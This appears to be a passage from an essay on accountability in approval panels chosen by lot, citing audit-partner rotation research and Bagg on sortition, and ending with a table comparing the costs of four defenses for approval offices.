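Most approvers are employees, so their employer can still fire them or deny them a promotion for approving a harmful request, even if a lottery assigned them to it. The objection that people chosen by lot cannot be rewarded or removed therefore applies less to them than to randomly selected legislators, but it applies more to volunteers or outsiders who serve once and leave.

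Audit partners provide some evidence that an organization can hold people to account without naming them publicly. *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, examined 3,973 partner changes from a period when the public did not know who the partners were. Partners who left a client before their five-year term ended were more likely to have had serious problems, such as a correction to the accounts or a critical inspection. This link was absent when an ordinary event such as retirement explained the early move. This suggests that audit firms removed some partners for poor work.

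An approval office could similarly keep each officer's vote secret from the requester but let an auditor see it later, along with the officer's recorded reasons. This would also partly answer Lafont's objection, because someone outside the panel could judge the panel's reasons.

A persuaded officer's reasons might convince the auditor too, so the auditor would also need to check the facts independently. If the action is irreversible, that check has to happen before the action is taken, so stronger accountability means a longer wait. Heavy penalties for wrongful approvals could make officers refuse too many legitimate requests, or discourage careful people from joining the pool.

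The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks random selection is more promising for overseeing officials than for making laws. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, he criticizes proposals that give randomly selected citizens the open-ended work of a legislature. An approval panel has a much narrower task, since it answers yes or no to a written request. But members who serve briefly would still depend on whoever prepares the file.

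### Costs of the four defenses

In this table, "data" marks costs that researchers have measured or that appear in records of real cases. The other entries are based only on reasoning.

| Defense | Expertise | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver diversity | Separating reviewers by group cost 0–0.9% of match quality (data, but with randomly formed groups) | Distant approvers may be unable to attend, as at ICANN in 2020 (data from one case) | Institutions may blame one another |
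| Rotation | No average loss of quality among audit partners; lower test scores after political turnover in Brazil but not Chile (data) | Audit reports took longer after a change of partner (data) | Officers may leave before harm appears, but loan officers reported more problems when they expected a successor (data) |
| Random selection | A 50% cap cost about 9% of match quality at one conference (data) | Little delay if the office replaces absent officers quickly | No reward of another term, but employers can still discipline staff |
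| Channel restriction | Officers lose advice from colleagues and AI assistants | Reading the original records alone takes longer | Easier to record what each officer saw, but harder for colleagues to question a decision |
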